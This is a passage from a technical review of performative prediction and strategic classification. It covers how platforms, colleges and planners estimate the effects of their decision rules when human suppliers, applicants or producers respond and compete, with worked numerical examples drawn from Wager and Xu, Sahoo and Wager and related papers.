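Perturbing each agent's rule separately gives the wrong gradient when agents compete for a limited number of places, customers or jobs. Suppose the platform in the click example displays only the 10 per cent of posts with the highest predictions. Near the best rule, adding 0.1 to one post's prediction would leave the cutoff where it is and raise that post's chance of display from 10 to about 12 per cent. Adding 0.1 to every prediction, by raising the rule's intercept, would also raise the cutoff by 0.1, so the platform would display the same posts as before. A regression on individual perturbations would therefore give an estimate that raising the intercept increases the share of posts displayed by about 0.2 per unit, although the true rate is zero.

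Wager and Xu illustrate the same mistake with an example from James Heckman and colleagues. A government wants to know how many more people would go to college if it subsidised tuition, so it gives the subsidy to a small random group and compares their enrolment with other people's. The group is too small to affect graduate wages. If everyone received the subsidy, there would be more graduates, their wage advantage would shrink, and college would become less attractive. Heckman and colleagues describe a case in which ignoring this effect makes estimates wrong by a factor of about ten.

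### A market for freelance work

Wager and Xu model a platform that pays freelance suppliers for each job. Every day, each of n potential suppliers decides whether to be active by comparing what they expect to earn on the platform with what they could earn elsewhere. The platform divides the day's jobs at random among the active suppliers. Expected earnings are the payment per job, p, times the match rate, which is the number of jobs an active supplier can expect. The match rate falls when more suppliers are active.

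Let μ be the share of suppliers who are active and d the number of jobs customers request per potential supplier. The match rate is ω(d/μ), where ω is a function that rises with demand per active supplier but flattens out as suppliers become busy. Let f(r) be the share of suppliers who would work for expected earnings of r. The market is in equilibrium when

μ = f(p ω(d/μ))

This is a mean-field equilibrium, in which each supplier responds to an average that no single supplier can noticeably change. It describes a market with infinitely many suppliers, and Wager and Xu prove that the share of active suppliers in a finite market approaches its equilibrium value as the number of suppliers grows.

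In the experiment, the platform offers supplier i a payment of p + hεᵢ, where εᵢ is a random sign. Half the payments go up and half go down, so the match rate barely changes. The platform then runs a regression with the payment change hεᵢ as the predictor and whether the supplier was active as the outcome. The slope, Δ, is the marginal response, which is how much one supplier's chance of being active rises per dollar if nobody else's payment changes.

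The platform needs the total response, μ′, which is how much the active share rises per dollar if every payment changes. Differentiating the equilibrium condition gives

μ′ = f′ · [ω − p ω′ (d/μ²) μ′]

The first term in the brackets is the gain from higher pay, and the second is the loss from a lower match rate. With the match rate fixed, only the first term remains, so Δ = f′ω. Substituting Δ/ω for f′ and solving for μ′ gives Wager and Xu's Lemma 4:

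μ′ = Δ/(1 + R), where R = (pΔ/μ) · (d/μ)(ω′/ω)

R is the product of two elasticities. The first is the percentage rise in supply when pay rises by 1 per cent and the match rate stays fixed. The second, which lies between 0 and 1, is the percentage fall in the match rate when supply grows by 1 per cent. If demand far exceeds supply, extra suppliers take hardly any work from the others, so the second elasticity is close to zero and the platform needs almost no correction.

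### A correction in numbers

Suppose customers pay $56 per job, the platform pays suppliers $16, and there are 0.4 requests per potential supplier each day. Suppliers handle one job at a time and lose any request that arrives while they are busy. Wager and Xu's queueing formula then gives ω(x) = x/(1 + x). Suppliers' minimum acceptable earnings are spread evenly between $0 and $20 a day. In equilibrium, 40 per cent of them are active, and each can expect to do half a job and earn $8 a day.

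Raising one supplier's payment by $1 increases expected earnings by $0.50 and the chance of being active by 0.025, so Δ = 0.025. The supply elasticity is 16 × 0.025/0.4 = 1, and the match-rate elasticity is 0.5, so R is 0.5. When everyone's payment changes, the total response is 0.025/1.5, or about 0.0167, which is one third smaller than the response when only one supplier's payment changes.

The effect on profit is larger. The table shows three estimates of how daily profit per potential supplier changes when the payment rises by $1.

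| What the estimate includes | Slope of profit |
|---|---|
| Each supplier's own profit only | +0.30 |
| Also jobs taken from other suppliers | +0.05 |
| Also suppliers who leave because the match rate falls | −0.033 |

The first row is what Munro's regression would estimate. It counts half a job a day for each new supplier, although suppliers who were already active would otherwise have done half of that work. The last row is the true slope, which is negative, so the platform should lower the payment. The best payment is about $14.47, which yields a profit of $8.03 per potential supplier, compared with $8.00 at $16. A platform that followed the uncorrected slope would keep raising the payment until it reached $28, where profit is only $6.60.

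The corrected slope still has sampling error. With 10,000 suppliers and h = $1, its standard error is about 0.022. The platform would need about 17,000 suppliers for the slope to be twice its standard error.

### What the platform has to know

The platform must know ω and how its revenue depends on supply and demand in advance, but it can measure demand and the active share afterwards. It doesn't need to know the suppliers' preferences or predict demand. Wager and Xu consider this realistic, since a ride-sharing company can study its own congestion more easily than it can anticipate how drivers will react to a new policy.

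The result can still be sensitive to errors in ω. If the platform in the example believed the match-rate elasticity was 0.4 instead of 0.5, it would estimate a profit slope of +0.014 and raise the payment. Adding suppliers would not correct this error. The platform cannot infer the elasticity from the current match rate, but it could estimate it by comparing match rates on days with different demand.

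The formula also relies on suppliers caring only about expected earnings, so that a 1 per cent fall in the match rate deters them as much as a 1 per cent pay cut. Risk-averse suppliers may mind the fall in the match rate more, because finding work is uncertain. If their satisfaction grows with the square root of pay, a 1 per cent fall in the match rate is as bad as a 2 per cent pay cut. The same Δ of 0.025 then implies a total response of 0.0125 instead of 0.0167. Wager and Xu give a version of the formula for risk-averse suppliers, but to use it the platform has to know how risk-averse they are.

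In some problems no such link exists. Suppose a health authority randomly varies people's chances of vaccination and measures who falls ill. This shows how much a vaccine protects the person who receives it, but not how much people benefit when those around them are vaccinated. The second effect is separate, because someone whose body does not respond to the vaccine still gains from living among people who are immune. Wager and Xu see no credible way to calculate the second effect from the first, and conclude that the authority would have to compare places with different infection rates.

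Competition can also increase the total response. A subsidy for renewable electricity may drive other producers out of the market, making room for more renewable ones. An experiment on individual producers could then understate the effect of a general subsidy.

### Convergence and the cost of the experiment

Wager and Xu's Theorem 6 states that the corrected profit slope converges to that day's true slope as the number of suppliers grows, provided h shrinks at a rate that Munro's theorem allows. Theorem 7, which Munro later adapted, shows that regret on day t then falls in proportion to 1/t if profit is strongly concave in the payment.

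They also give market conditions under which profit is strongly concave. The main ones are that the platform earns a fixed amount per job, each further rise in expected earnings attracts fewer new suppliers, and extra demand becomes steadily harder to match. It is easier for a platform to judge whether these conditions are plausible than to judge the shape of its profit function directly.

The experiment has a small cost. Suppliers with higher payments are more likely to be active, so the platform pays slightly more per job on average without getting more work done. Theorem 9 shows that this cost is at most proportional to h². In the example, it is 1.25 cents per potential supplier per day when h is $1, and about 0.3 cents when h is $0.50, compared with a profit of $8.

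The platform could avoid the correction by paying everyone the same amount on a given day and comparing days, but changes in demand would then hide the effect of the payment. Suppose demand in the example is 0.3 or 0.5 each day, with equal probability. Profit at $16 is about $6.57 on a quiet day and $9.25 on a busy one, while average profit differs by only about $0.06 between paying $15 and paying $17. The platform would need about 7,500 days, or more than 20 years, for that difference to reach two standard errors. Individual perturbations instead compare suppliers on the same day, and the true slope is negative on both kinds of day.

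A platform could make larger changes or adjust for the weather. But a method that observes only one noisy total per day still cannot match the rate of about 1/T that individual perturbations allow, because of Shamir's limit on bandit methods.

Wager and Xu compare the two approaches in 1,000 simulated markets over 200 days. The alternative method tries random common payments for the first 40 to 200 days, fits a curve to the profits and then uses the payment that looks best. They repeat the comparison with surge pricing, which automatically raises pay when demand is high relative to supply.

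| Average daily regret | Individual perturbations | Common payments, best result |
|---|---|---|
| While learning | 0.025 | 0.57 |
| Afterwards | 0.0045 | 0.12 |
| While learning, with surge pricing | 0.013 | 0.63 |
| Afterwards, with surge pricing | 0.0024 | 0.29 |

In the market without surge pricing, no single trial length gave both of the results in the last column. Surge pricing raised the best achievable profit by only 0.06, so a poor method of choosing the payment could lose more profit than surge pricing added. However, the comparison favours individual perturbations, because the simulated platform knows ω exactly and suppliers behave exactly as the model assumes. Wager and Xu also acknowledge that a more sophisticated way of varying common payments might do somewhat better.

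### When the number of places is fixed

In Sahoo and Wager's model, a college with a fixed number of places scores applicants with weights β and admits those above a threshold. Each year, it sets the threshold to fill exactly those places. Applicants know the weights and the previous year's threshold, and decide how much to improve their grades and test scores. Their efforts change the distribution of scores, which changes the new threshold, and the next year's applicants respond to that threshold.

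If applicants have imperfect control over their scores, this process can settle down. Sahoo and Wager prove that a single equilibrium threshold exists when the variance of the random variation in scores is large enough for each applicant's effort to change smoothly with the threshold. If the variance is at least twice that minimum, the threshold is certain to converge from any starting point. For the student in the earlier example, whose cost is one tenth of the squared improvement in points, this raises the required standard deviation from about 1.1 to 1.6 points. With a finite number of applicants, the threshold keeps fluctuating from year to year, but it stays close to the equilibrium if there are many applicants.

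The gradient of the college's objective then has two parts. The model gradient is the effect of changing β with the threshold fixed. It includes applicants' responses to the weights and is what Munro's regression estimates. The equilibrium gradient is the effect of the change in the threshold that follows:

equilibrium gradient = (effect of the threshold on the objective) × ∂s/∂β

where s is the equilibrium threshold. The college perturbs the weights for each applicant, and also tells each one that it will add a few points to their score or subtract a few, which has the same effect as a personal threshold. Regressing outcomes on the weight changes gives the model gradient, and regressing them on the threshold changes gives the first factor of the equilibrium gradient.

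The second factor follows from the fixed number of places. Let A be the rate at which the share of applicants above a fixed cutoff rises with β, and B the rate at which it rises when applicants aim for a higher threshold. Let g be the density of scores at the cutoff, so that raising the cutoff by a point excludes a share g of applicants. Keeping the number of admissions constant requires

∂s/∂β = A/(g − B)

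Suppose a one-unit rise in the weight on tests would lift another 3 per cent of applicants above the current cutoff. Each point added to the cutoff excludes 3 per cent, but also prompts enough extra work to bring 1 per cent back. To keep the number admitted constant, the cutoff must rise by 0.03/(0.03 − 0.01) = 1.5 points. If all the applicants near the cutoff are equally valuable to the college, the model gradient includes a gain from admitting 3 per cent more of them, but the equilibrium gradient cancels it exactly, so the college can gain only by changing which applicants it admits.

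The college can vary the threshold directly for each applicant, so it does not need a behavioural assumption like the one about expected earnings. A freelance platform could similarly give some suppliers slightly higher priority for jobs and tell them so. It would then observe how suppliers respond to the match rate instead of inferring this from their response to pay.

### The college admissions experiment

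Sahoo and Wager test their method on simulated applicants based on a survey that followed American pupils who were in eighth grade in 1988. The data include four test scores and five average grades for each of 14,915 students. The simulation assumes that improving test scores is equally hard for everyone, but that improving grades is easier for students from families of higher socioeconomic status. They reduce the students to eight representative types to keep the computation manageable. The college admits 30 per cent of applicants.

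The table compares three methods. The capacity-aware method estimates the benefit of admission from a randomised trial and admits the applicants with the highest predicted benefit, ignoring strategic behaviour. The strategy-aware method follows the model gradient alone. The competition-aware method follows the sum of the model and equilibrium gradients. Each method has three possible goals: months of college attendance, underlying academic ability, and admitting students of low socioeconomic status. The table gives the average value per applicant, counting rejected applicants as zero.

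| Method | Months attended | Academic ability | Low socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity-aware | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.63 |
| Strategy-aware | 5.10 | 2.65 | 1.71 |
| Competition-aware | 5.95 | 2.77 | 2.71 |

The competition-aware method has the highest average for every goal, though for academic ability its lead over the capacity-aware method is smaller than that method's margin of error of 0.21. Its advantage over the strategy-aware method is statistically clear for all three goals. When the goal is months attended, the strategy-aware method gives similar positive weights to all nine characteristics, which raises most applicants' scores, as one would expect from a method that counts extra admissions as a gain even though there are no extra places. Sahoo and Wager also find that the model and equilibrium gradients are often large and opposed. Their sum is then much smaller than either,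 so small errors in either can matter a lot.

The weights for the third goal reveal a weakness in the simulation. In the run that Sahoo and Wager report in detail, the competition-aware method gives all five grades negative weights, between −0.30 and −0.55, so applicants could improve their chances by getting worse grades. The simulation assumes that lowering a grade takes as much effort as raising it by the same amount. In reality, a student could lower a grade just by leaving an exam early, so the gain for this goal would probably not hold outside the simulation.

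The gradient methods also use a million applicants at each of 50 updates. A college that admits students once a year would need at least 50 years to make that many updates. The methods are better suited to a platform that handles many people every day.

Competition matters less in a simpler simulation, where half the applicants are well qualified and the other half are less qualified but can easily inflate one of two characteristics. Well-qualified applicants make up 35 per cent of those admitted under the capacity-aware method, compared with 69 per cent under the best rule. The strategy-aware method comes within about 0.04 of the best value, which is less than its margin of error, so accounting for competition adds little.

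### Effects that work through prices

*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Kuang and Wager, 2025) extends the approach to trials in which a treatment changes market prices. An ordinary trial within one market estimates the direct effect of treating one person while prices stay the same, but not the indirect effect on everyone else through prices. To estimate the indirect effect, the planner also gives each person a small random discount or surcharge. From the responses, the planner estimates how purchases and outcomes depend on price, then calculates how far the price must move to absorb the demand that the treatment creates and how that price change affects people's outcomes.

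An earlier version of *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) simulates a freelance platform that sends suppliers reminders to take a second job. The estimated direct effect on supplier revenue is 0.227, but the extra work lowers the market price, and the resulting indirect effect of −0.173 offsets more than three quarters of that gain.

Price effects can also harm people outside a programme. Filmer, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children*, studied payments to poor households in the Philippines. The payments raised the price of perishable foods in some markets and increased stunting by 11 percentage points among children whose households received no payments.

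Munro, Kuang and Wager's *Supplemental Appendix for Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* fits a model of the egg market to data from remote villages in that study. The fitted model implies that a trial within one village would find that the payments raise eligible children's height for age by about 0.45 standard deviations. When all eligible households receive the payments, egg prices rise by 3 per cent, which lowers every child's height for age by about 0.13 and leaves eligible children with a net gain of 0.32. These figures are rough because the remote villages had few ineligible children, but they show how a trial could overstate the benefit to recipients and miss the harm to others.

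A planner who cannot vary prices can restrict the search to rules that would leave prices as they were in the trial. The trial data are then enough to find the best of these rules. Munro and colleagues apply this to a Mexican cash-transfer programme, choosing recipients to raise farm income without increasing demand for land. The estimated gain over choosing the same share of recipients at random is about five times its standard error. The restriction rules out any policy whose benefits depend on changing prices.

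Munro (2025), in *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets*, considers auctions and matching systems in which participants have no reason to misstate their preferences. In these markets, the planner can apply slightly altered rules to data from a single market instead of perturbing the live market.

### When the mean-field assumption fails

All the methods that estimate these market effects from individual perturbations need many agents who affect each other only through a few shared quantities, such as a match rate, a threshold or a price. A small market may not meet these conditions. If four suppliers share four requests a day in the freelance example, a fifth would cut the match rate from 0.50 to 0.44. Wager and Xu assume that suppliers ignore their own effect on the market, but suppliers in such a small market might anticipate it when deciding whether to work. Their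 measured response would then already include some of the effect of competition, and the formula would correct for that part twice. Munro and colleagues also warn that markets in which individual firms have substantial power would probably need different techniques.

Having many agents is not enough for Wager and Xu's approach to work if competition is local. A city may have thousands of hairdressers, each competing mainly with three or four nearby. If one shop changed its price, customers could move between it and its neighbours, and no single citywide quantity would capture the effect. Wager and Xu expect their approach to extend to a few connected submarkets, such as neighbouring cities, if each has many suppliers, but it would not extend to thousands of separate markets with a few suppliers each.

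People may also influence each other directly. If drivers decide whether to work partly because their friends do, a higher payment for one driver affects others even when the match rate stays the same. Neither the regression nor the correction would include this effect.

A platform that operates in many cities could test for such problems by raising every supplier's payment in a random selection of cities and comparing the change in supply with the total response predicted from individual perturbations. The comparison would be imprecise with too few cities, but a large discrepancy would show that the model had left out something important.

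## What changes when agents respond slowly or look ahead?

The perturbation method assumes that people have fully responded to a rule by the time the planner measures the results, and that they ignore how their behaviour will affect later rules. But drivers may take months to notice a new parking price, so an early measurement captures only part of their response. A regular customer may also turn down a purchase today to get better prices later, in which case the planner measures behaviour meant to mislead it.

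### Measuring too early

Suppose that producers in the click example post in every round and adjust gradually. A producer who currently buys m fake clicks, and whose best response is γβ1, buys

m + a(γβ1 − m)

in the next round, where a is the fraction of the gap that producers close each round. After w rounds under the same weight, they have closed a fraction 1 − (1 − a)^w of the original gap.

Now suppose the platform waits for everyone to settle, gives each producer a perturbed weight and measures the losses w rounds later. Producers will have responded to only part of the perturbation, so the regression estimates

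direct part + [1 − (1 − a)^w] × response part

The table shows the result when producers close a fifth of the gap in each round. It ignores sampling error and the small bias from h. The last column is the weight at which the platform would stop if it always measured after that many rounds.

| Rounds before measuring | Share of response measured | Slope at naive rule | Slope at stable rule | Final weight β1 |
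|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.05 | 0.858 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 2.51 | 0.17 | 0.824 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 2.84 | 0.22 | 0.811 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 0.25 | 0.805 |

A platform that measures after one round ends up closer to the stable weight of 0.875 than to the best weight of 0.805. It would also need about 440,000 producers instead of 17,500 to detect the slope at the stable rule, because the slope it measures is only a fifth as large.

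Waiting helps only if each producer keeps the same signs throughout. If the platform drew new signs every round, past adjustments would be unrelated to the current signs, so the regression would capture only a fraction a of the response part, however long the experiment lasted.

Measuring early can also overstate a response. Customers who see a temporary discount may buy now what they would have bought next month, so sales rise more at first than they would under a permanent price cut.

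### Waiting for the response to settle

Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) build the wait into the algorithm in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*. In their model, a fraction *a* of each round's data comes from D(β), the distribution that the current rule would eventually produce, and the rest comes from the previous round's distribution. This would happen if a fraction *a* of people became aware of the rule in each round. For a small perturbation, this has the same effect on the gradient as everyone adjusting partway.

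The planner divides time into epochs. In each epoch it draws one random direction, keeps the perturbed rule in place for w rounds and then forms a one-point gradient estimate from a single observed loss. After w rounds the old data's share has fallen to (1 − a)^w, which drops below 1 per cent after 21 rounds if a = 0.2. Later epochs have to be longer because the remaining bias must shrink along with the steps. Ray and colleagues derive a waiting rule in which w grows like log t/(2 log(1/(1 − a))) in epoch t. With a = 0.2, the wait increases by only about ten rounds between epoch 100 and epoch 10,000.

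The result assumes a bounded loss, smooth first and second derivatives, and the conditions from Miller and colleagues that make the planner's loss strongly convex. The planner then needs on the order of K²ε^(−4) log(1/ε) rounds to get within a distance ε of the best rule. Slow adjustment therefore adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of rounds needed when people respond at once and the planner sees one loss at a time.

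Ray and colleagues test the method in a simulation based on SFpark, a San Francisco programme that changed parking prices about every eight weeks to keep 60 to 80 per cent of spaces occupied. Their methods came closer to a target of 70 per cent than the programme did, and usually with lower prices. But the simulation assumes that occupancy changes linearly with price, along a line the researchers fitted to the first and last prices and occupancies. On one block that line implies that higher prices attract more drivers, so it probably reflects changes other than price too.

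Ray and colleagues estimate that drivers on a block of Beach Street close only about 4 per cent of the remaining gap between their current and eventual behaviour each week. After eight weeks, drivers would have made 28 per cent of their eventual adjustment, and reaching 95 per cent would take about 72 weeks. Measuring early does less harm here than with clicks, because price affects the loss almost entirely through drivers' behaviour. Underestimating their response therefore makes the gradient smaller without moving the point where it is zero very far. In the fitted model, a planner who measured after eight weeks would make the price change about 5 per cent too small, and one who measured after a single week would make it about a third too small. Ray and colleagues still found that the perturbation method did better with frequent price changes, because its estimates are so noisy that it needs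 many of them.

### Using the data from the waiting period

Waiting discards most of the observations. Liu, Li and Wai (2023), in *Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data*, use all of them but give the later ones more weight. Their data follow a Markov chain, in which each observation depends on the previous one and on the current rule. Their guarantee requires that, under a fixed rule, the distribution approaches its long-run form at least as fast as ρ^w shrinks, for some ρ below 1. The loss must also be bounded, and the long-run distribution, the transitions and the gradient must change smoothly with the rule. The loss need not be convex, so the guarantee concerns a stationary point.

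The planner keeps one random direction throughout each epoch and makes a small update after every observation. An observation j rounds before the end of the epoch has weight λ^j. With λ = 0.5, the last four observations have weights of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and with λ = 0 the planner uses only the last. Epoch k lasts about 2 log(1 + k)/log(1/max(ρ, λ)) rounds. If ρ is 0.8 and λ is 0.5, epoch 1,000 lasts about 62 rounds.

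The two timescales in the title are the rates at which the perturbations and the steps shrink, which are k^(−1/6) and k^(−2/3) at epoch k. Over the first million epochs, the perturbations become 10 times smaller and the steps 10,000 times smaller. Smaller perturbations add noise, but the steps shrink fast enough to offset it. The average squared length of the gradient then falls like T^(−1/3) over T epochs.

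Liu and colleagues also warn against collecting data under the perturbed rule, calculating the loss of both the perturbed and the unperturbed rule on those data, and using the difference. This removes much of the noise, but it holds people's behaviour fixed in the comparison and so estimates only the direct part of the gradient. In their simulation, this shortcut converged to a rule that was not a stationary point, while their own method reached a stationary point at close to the predicted rate. A λ of 0.5 gave faster progress at first than 0.25, but larger fluctuations later.

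Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, try to predict the long-run response from short-run changes. Their method, stateful performative gradient descent, summarises the data by a few parameters, such as the average of each characteristic. It then estimates how this round's parameters depend on the current rule and on last round's parameters. With a single parameter, the long-run response is

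short-run response/(1 − carryover)

where the carryover is the share of last round's value that persists. The formula adds up the immediate effect and everything that carries over into later rounds. In the click example with a = 0.2, raising β1 by 1 adds an average of 0.15 clicks in the first round, and the carryover is 0.8. The long-run response is therefore 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, the correct value, and the platform does not have to wait for it.

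The division magnifies errors when adjustment is slow. If the platform estimated the carryover at 0.85, it would predict a long-run response of 1.0. The result also depends on which parameters the platform tracks. If it tracked only average clicks, it would estimate a response part of zero at the stable rule, because the intercept already corrects the average there. It would stop at 0.875 without noticing that a higher weight also widens the differences between producers.

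Besides smoothness and a bounded loss, Izzo and colleagues assume that the form of the distribution is known, that the influence of old data fades, and that some of this influence carries over from each round to the next. The planner estimates short-run effects from at least the last 2K rounds when the data have as many parameters as the rule has coefficients. It adds small random changes to its steps so that the rules differ enough to estimate these effects. The smallest squared gradient over T rounds is then of order T^(−1/5) + e^(1/5), where e is the error in measuring each round's parameters. More rounds do not reduce the second term, so the planner also needs large batches to keep e small.

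The last column of the table shows the factor by which the number of rounds must grow to halve the error under each guarantee, ignoring logarithms. In the first row, the error is the distance from the best rule, and in the other rows it is the length of the gradient.

| Method | What the planner does | Rounds needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | Waits, then uses the last observation | 16 times |
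| Liu and colleagues | Uses every observation, with more weight on later ones | 64 times |
| Izzo and colleagues | Predicts the long-run response | 1,024 times, with a small enough e |

The third guarantee looks particularly weak because, according to Hikima and Takeda, the number of observations it requires grows with K^25.5. But the method did far better than its guarantee in simulations. When the data needed 64 rounds to settle, it came close to the best result within 50 rounds, while the methods that rely on waiting fell well short. In a spam simulation, it found the best rule after six deployments. Those simulations used data of the form the method assumes, which is the most favourable case.

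### Whichever side moves more slowly leads

A planner can also choose how often to update, and this can reverse the order of moves in the game. Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing messages that get past it. If the platform retrains it every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers move first and the platform responds, so they should write messages that will get past the retrained filter. Drivers on ride-sharing platforms have done something similar, logging off together to trigger higher surge prices and then returning.

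In their model, an epoch is the time between two updates by the slower side, and the faster side makes τ updates within it. Suppose the planner is slower and uses the one-point method of Flaxman and colleagues, and the planner's loss is convex once agents have responded. If the agents' average regret within an epoch vanishes as τ grows, the planner's total regret over T epochs approaches a bound of order √K · T^(3/4), the same as when agents respond immediately. If the planner is faster and finds its best response between any two updates by the agents, both sides' average losses approach those of the game in which the agents lead. The perturbation method therefore finds the planner's optimum only if the agents adapt faster than the planner updates.

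Zrnic and colleagues also state that a fixed epoch length is enough if agents take gradient steps on a suitably curved objective and start each epoch where they finished the last. The click example contradicts this. The producers adjust gradually, which meets these conditions, yet with five rounds per epoch and a new perturbation each epoch, the platform settles at 0.824 instead of 0.805. The proof omits the change in the perturbation between epochs, which agents also need time to adjust to. It also omits a factor of K/h that multiplies the agents' remaining error. In this example, an epoch length that grows with log T would restore the rate.

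Leading is not always an advantage for the planner. In one of their examples, a planner predicts an outcome by linear regression, and agents can shift their characteristics by a distance of up to 2 without penalty. If the true coefficients have length 1, manipulation adds 0.4 to the planner's loss when the planner leads but only 0.25 when the agents lead. Agents who lead shift by only 1, because the planner would respond to a larger shift by reducing the weights so much that the agents would gain less. They gain 0.5 in predicted outcome, compared with 0.4 when the planner leads, so both sides do better when the agents lead. This result depends on the planner's rule having no intercept. With an intercept, the planner could subtract the common shift, and the order of moves would not affect its loss.

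Their second example does not depend on this, because only agents in the negative class manipulate. The planner uses logistic regression, and Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when the agents lead. In simulations of 50,000 epochs, both sides did clearly better with the agents leading when agents could shift by up to 2 and the positive class made up 10 or 50 per cent of the population. With a limit of 1, or a positive class of 90 per cent, the order made no difference. In a further simulation, which replaced the limit with a penalty on manipulation, both sides again did better with the agents leading, except when the penalty was high and most agents were in the positive class.

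These results treat the agents as a single player who anticipates the planner's reaction. If producers in the click example acted this way, they would buy no fake clicks, because the platform would subtract the average inflation and leave them with only the cost. The platform could then set β1 = 1, and its loss would fall to 1, from 1.117 when it leads. But each producer would gain by secretly buying clicks while the others did not. Thousands of independent producers would therefore respond to the weight they expected, and a platform that refitted its rule quickly would end up at the stable rule, with a loss of 1.125. A planner should follow only if it faces a few large agents or a well-organised group.

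### Online optimisation with memory

When responses are slow, the planner's loss in each round depends on earlier rules as well as the current one. *Online Convex Optimization Against Adversaries with Memory and Application to Statistical Arbitrage* (2013) studies this problem for losses that depend on the last m + 1 decisions:

ℓₜ(βₜ₋ₘ, …, βₜ)

The benchmark is the loss from using one rule in all of those rounds, so that its effects have time to build up. The resulting measure, called policy regret, extends Stackelberg regret to agents that respond slowly.

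*Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) splits policy regret into two parts. The first is the difference between the actual loss and the settled loss, which is the loss if the current rule had always been in place. The second is ordinary regret on the settled losses. If the rule changes slowly, the first part is small because the last few rules are nearly the same. Gradient descent with small steps therefore has policy regret of order √T for convex losses and log T for strongly convex ones.

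When agents adjust gradually, the influence of an old rule fades but never disappears, so a fixed m does not quite describe their behaviour. In *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory*, Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg (2022) replace m with an effective memory capacity H, which measures the maximum influence of past decisions on present losses. They prove that policy regret is at most of order √(HT), show that no method can improve on this in the worst case, and apply the result to a version of performative prediction.

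In the basic version of the problem, the planner learns after each round the loss that any sequence of decisions would have produced. With bandit feedback, the planner has to perturb the rule instead, and changing the perturbation every round keeps the rule moving by about h, no matter how small the steps are. Keeping each perturbation for a whole epoch reduces this movement and gives people time to respond to the perturbed rule.

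People can also respond slowly because they do not know the current rule. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), agents respond to a weighted average of past classifiers, with less weight on older ones. If producers learned about the platform's weights in this way, a regression on the round in which the platform introduced a perturbation would recover only the direct part.

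### Agents who try to steer the rule

People who expect to meet the planner again may act against their immediate interests to influence it. Suppose a regular customer would gain $2 by buying now, but could get a $5 coupon on every later visit by refusing once. If the customer values each visit at 90 per cent of the one before, coupons that start on the next visit are worth $45 today. The customer therefore refuses, and the seller wrongly concludes that the customer buys only with a coupon. More experiments of the same kind would not correct the error, because the experiments make refusing worthwhile.

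Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose that the planner delay its reaction. If the coupons started only 31 visits later, they would be worth about $1.91 today, and the customer would buy. More generally, suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that agents discount each round by a factor d, and that the planner ignores the most recent D rounds. The total future gain from misleading the planner is then at most

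d^D/(1 − d)

so agents have no reason to sacrifice more than this today. With d = 0.9, a delay of 70 rounds is enough to keep the sacrifice below 0.01. With d = 0.99, the corresponding figure is 922 rounds.

The planner must also use an algorithm that tolerates small departures from best responses. For strategic classification, Haghtalab and colleagues combine delays with the one-point method and obtain regret of order (1/(1 − d))^(1/4) · √K · T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the bound by a factor of only about 1.8. But the planner has to know how much agents discount the future, and the bound becomes useless as d approaches 1. A planner who waits also reacts late to genuine changes in the population.

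Large batches also offer some protection, even if people return. In a batch of 1,000 with h = 0.1, a producer who changes their squared error by 1 moves the estimated slope by about 0.01. If the platform updated after every producer, the same change would move the estimate by 10. A coordinated group has more influence. If 25 producers who drew the lower weight each raised their squared error by 1, they would cancel the slope of 0.25 at the stable rule, and the platform would have no reason to lower the weight.

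A decision rule that protects against manipulation can do worse than a standard one when agents are honest. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024) studies a recommender whose options misreport their characteristics to be chosen more often. In its simulations, LinUCB, a standard algorithm, did better than the proposed mechanism while the options were truthful. After the options had adapted to the algorithm for 20 epochs, the mechanism did better because it limited what they could gain by misreporting.

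*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) criticises models in which users respond only once to a deployed algorithm. It lets users adapt over time and finds that classification suffers less when they rely more on imitating each other. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) follows people through a series of increasingly difficult classifiers with increasing rewards. At each stage they can either make a real improvement or game the classifier by changing only what it measures. The paper compares people who never improve with people who never game the classifier, and looks for sequences in which honest effort brings more reward in the long run. An experiment at one stage could miss this advantage, because part of the reward for real improvement comes later.

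A rule may also change people's future costs of responding. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of a school whose admissions decisions this year affect later applicants' costs in ways it cannot fully predict. The planner in the paper therefore chooses a rule that allows for a range of possible future costs. In the click example, a high weight might attract more sellers of fake clicks. If this doubled every producer's γ, the best weight would fall from 0.805 to about 0.63. Perturbing individual weights would not reveal this effect, even after a long wait, because new sellers respond to the average weight across the platform, not to any one producer's.

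## Is it better to model how agents respond?

The perturbation method works without a theory of how people respond, but it requires data from many people. A planner who assumes a form for the response, for instance that fake clicks rise in proportion to the reward for them, can estimate the response from far fewer people and then calculate the results of untried rules. If the assumed form is wrong, the planner may settle on a poor rule, and more data will not correct the mistake.

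### Learning the response to fake clicks

In the click example, the weight affects only two features of the data that matter to the platform's loss: the mean of clicks (0.75β1) and their variance (1 + 0.1875β1²).

Suppose the platform has data from before it used clicks (weight 0) and from the naive rule (weight 1). Mean clicks rose from 0 to 0.75, and their variance rose from 1 to 1.1875. If the platform assumes that X = Z + γβ1, with γ unrelated to quality, the rise in the mean is the average of γ and the rise in the variance is the variance of γ. The platform can then write down the whole loss function and find the best weight, 0.805, having deployed only one rule based on clicks and run no experiment.

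With 500 producers under each weight, the standard error of the estimated best weight would be about 0.04, and the resulting rule's expected loss would be about 0.005 above the minimum. By comparison, a platform using perturbations of 0.1 at the stable rule needed 17,500 producers just to establish that the weight should fall.

### Estimating how the data move

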